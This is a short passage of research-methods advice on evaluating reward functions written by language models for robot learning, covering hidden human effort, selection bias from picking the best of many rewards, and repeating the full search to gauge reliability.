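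Human work is the easiest resource to overlook. A researcher who rewrites prompts, watches videos and rejects implausible candidates is still designing the reward, even if they write none of its code. The total should also include the hours spent labelling, resetting the robot and investigating failures.

Choosing the best of many candidate rewards can also exaggerate how well it works. If 20 rewards all produce policies with a true success rate of 50%, and each policy is tested for 10 episodes, there is about a 68% chance that at least one policy will succeed 8 times or more. The chosen reward therefore needs a final test on episodes that weren't used to select it, preferably with new random seeds and object positions.

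Repeating only the last training run misses the variation between the reward programs a language model writes. If ten policies learn from one program, the results show only how reliably that program works. Researchers have to repeat the whole search, with new programs each time, to find out how reliably the method works. They should also report how many programs failed to run, how many a person repaired, and the exact model version and prompts, since a commercial model can change while keeping its name.
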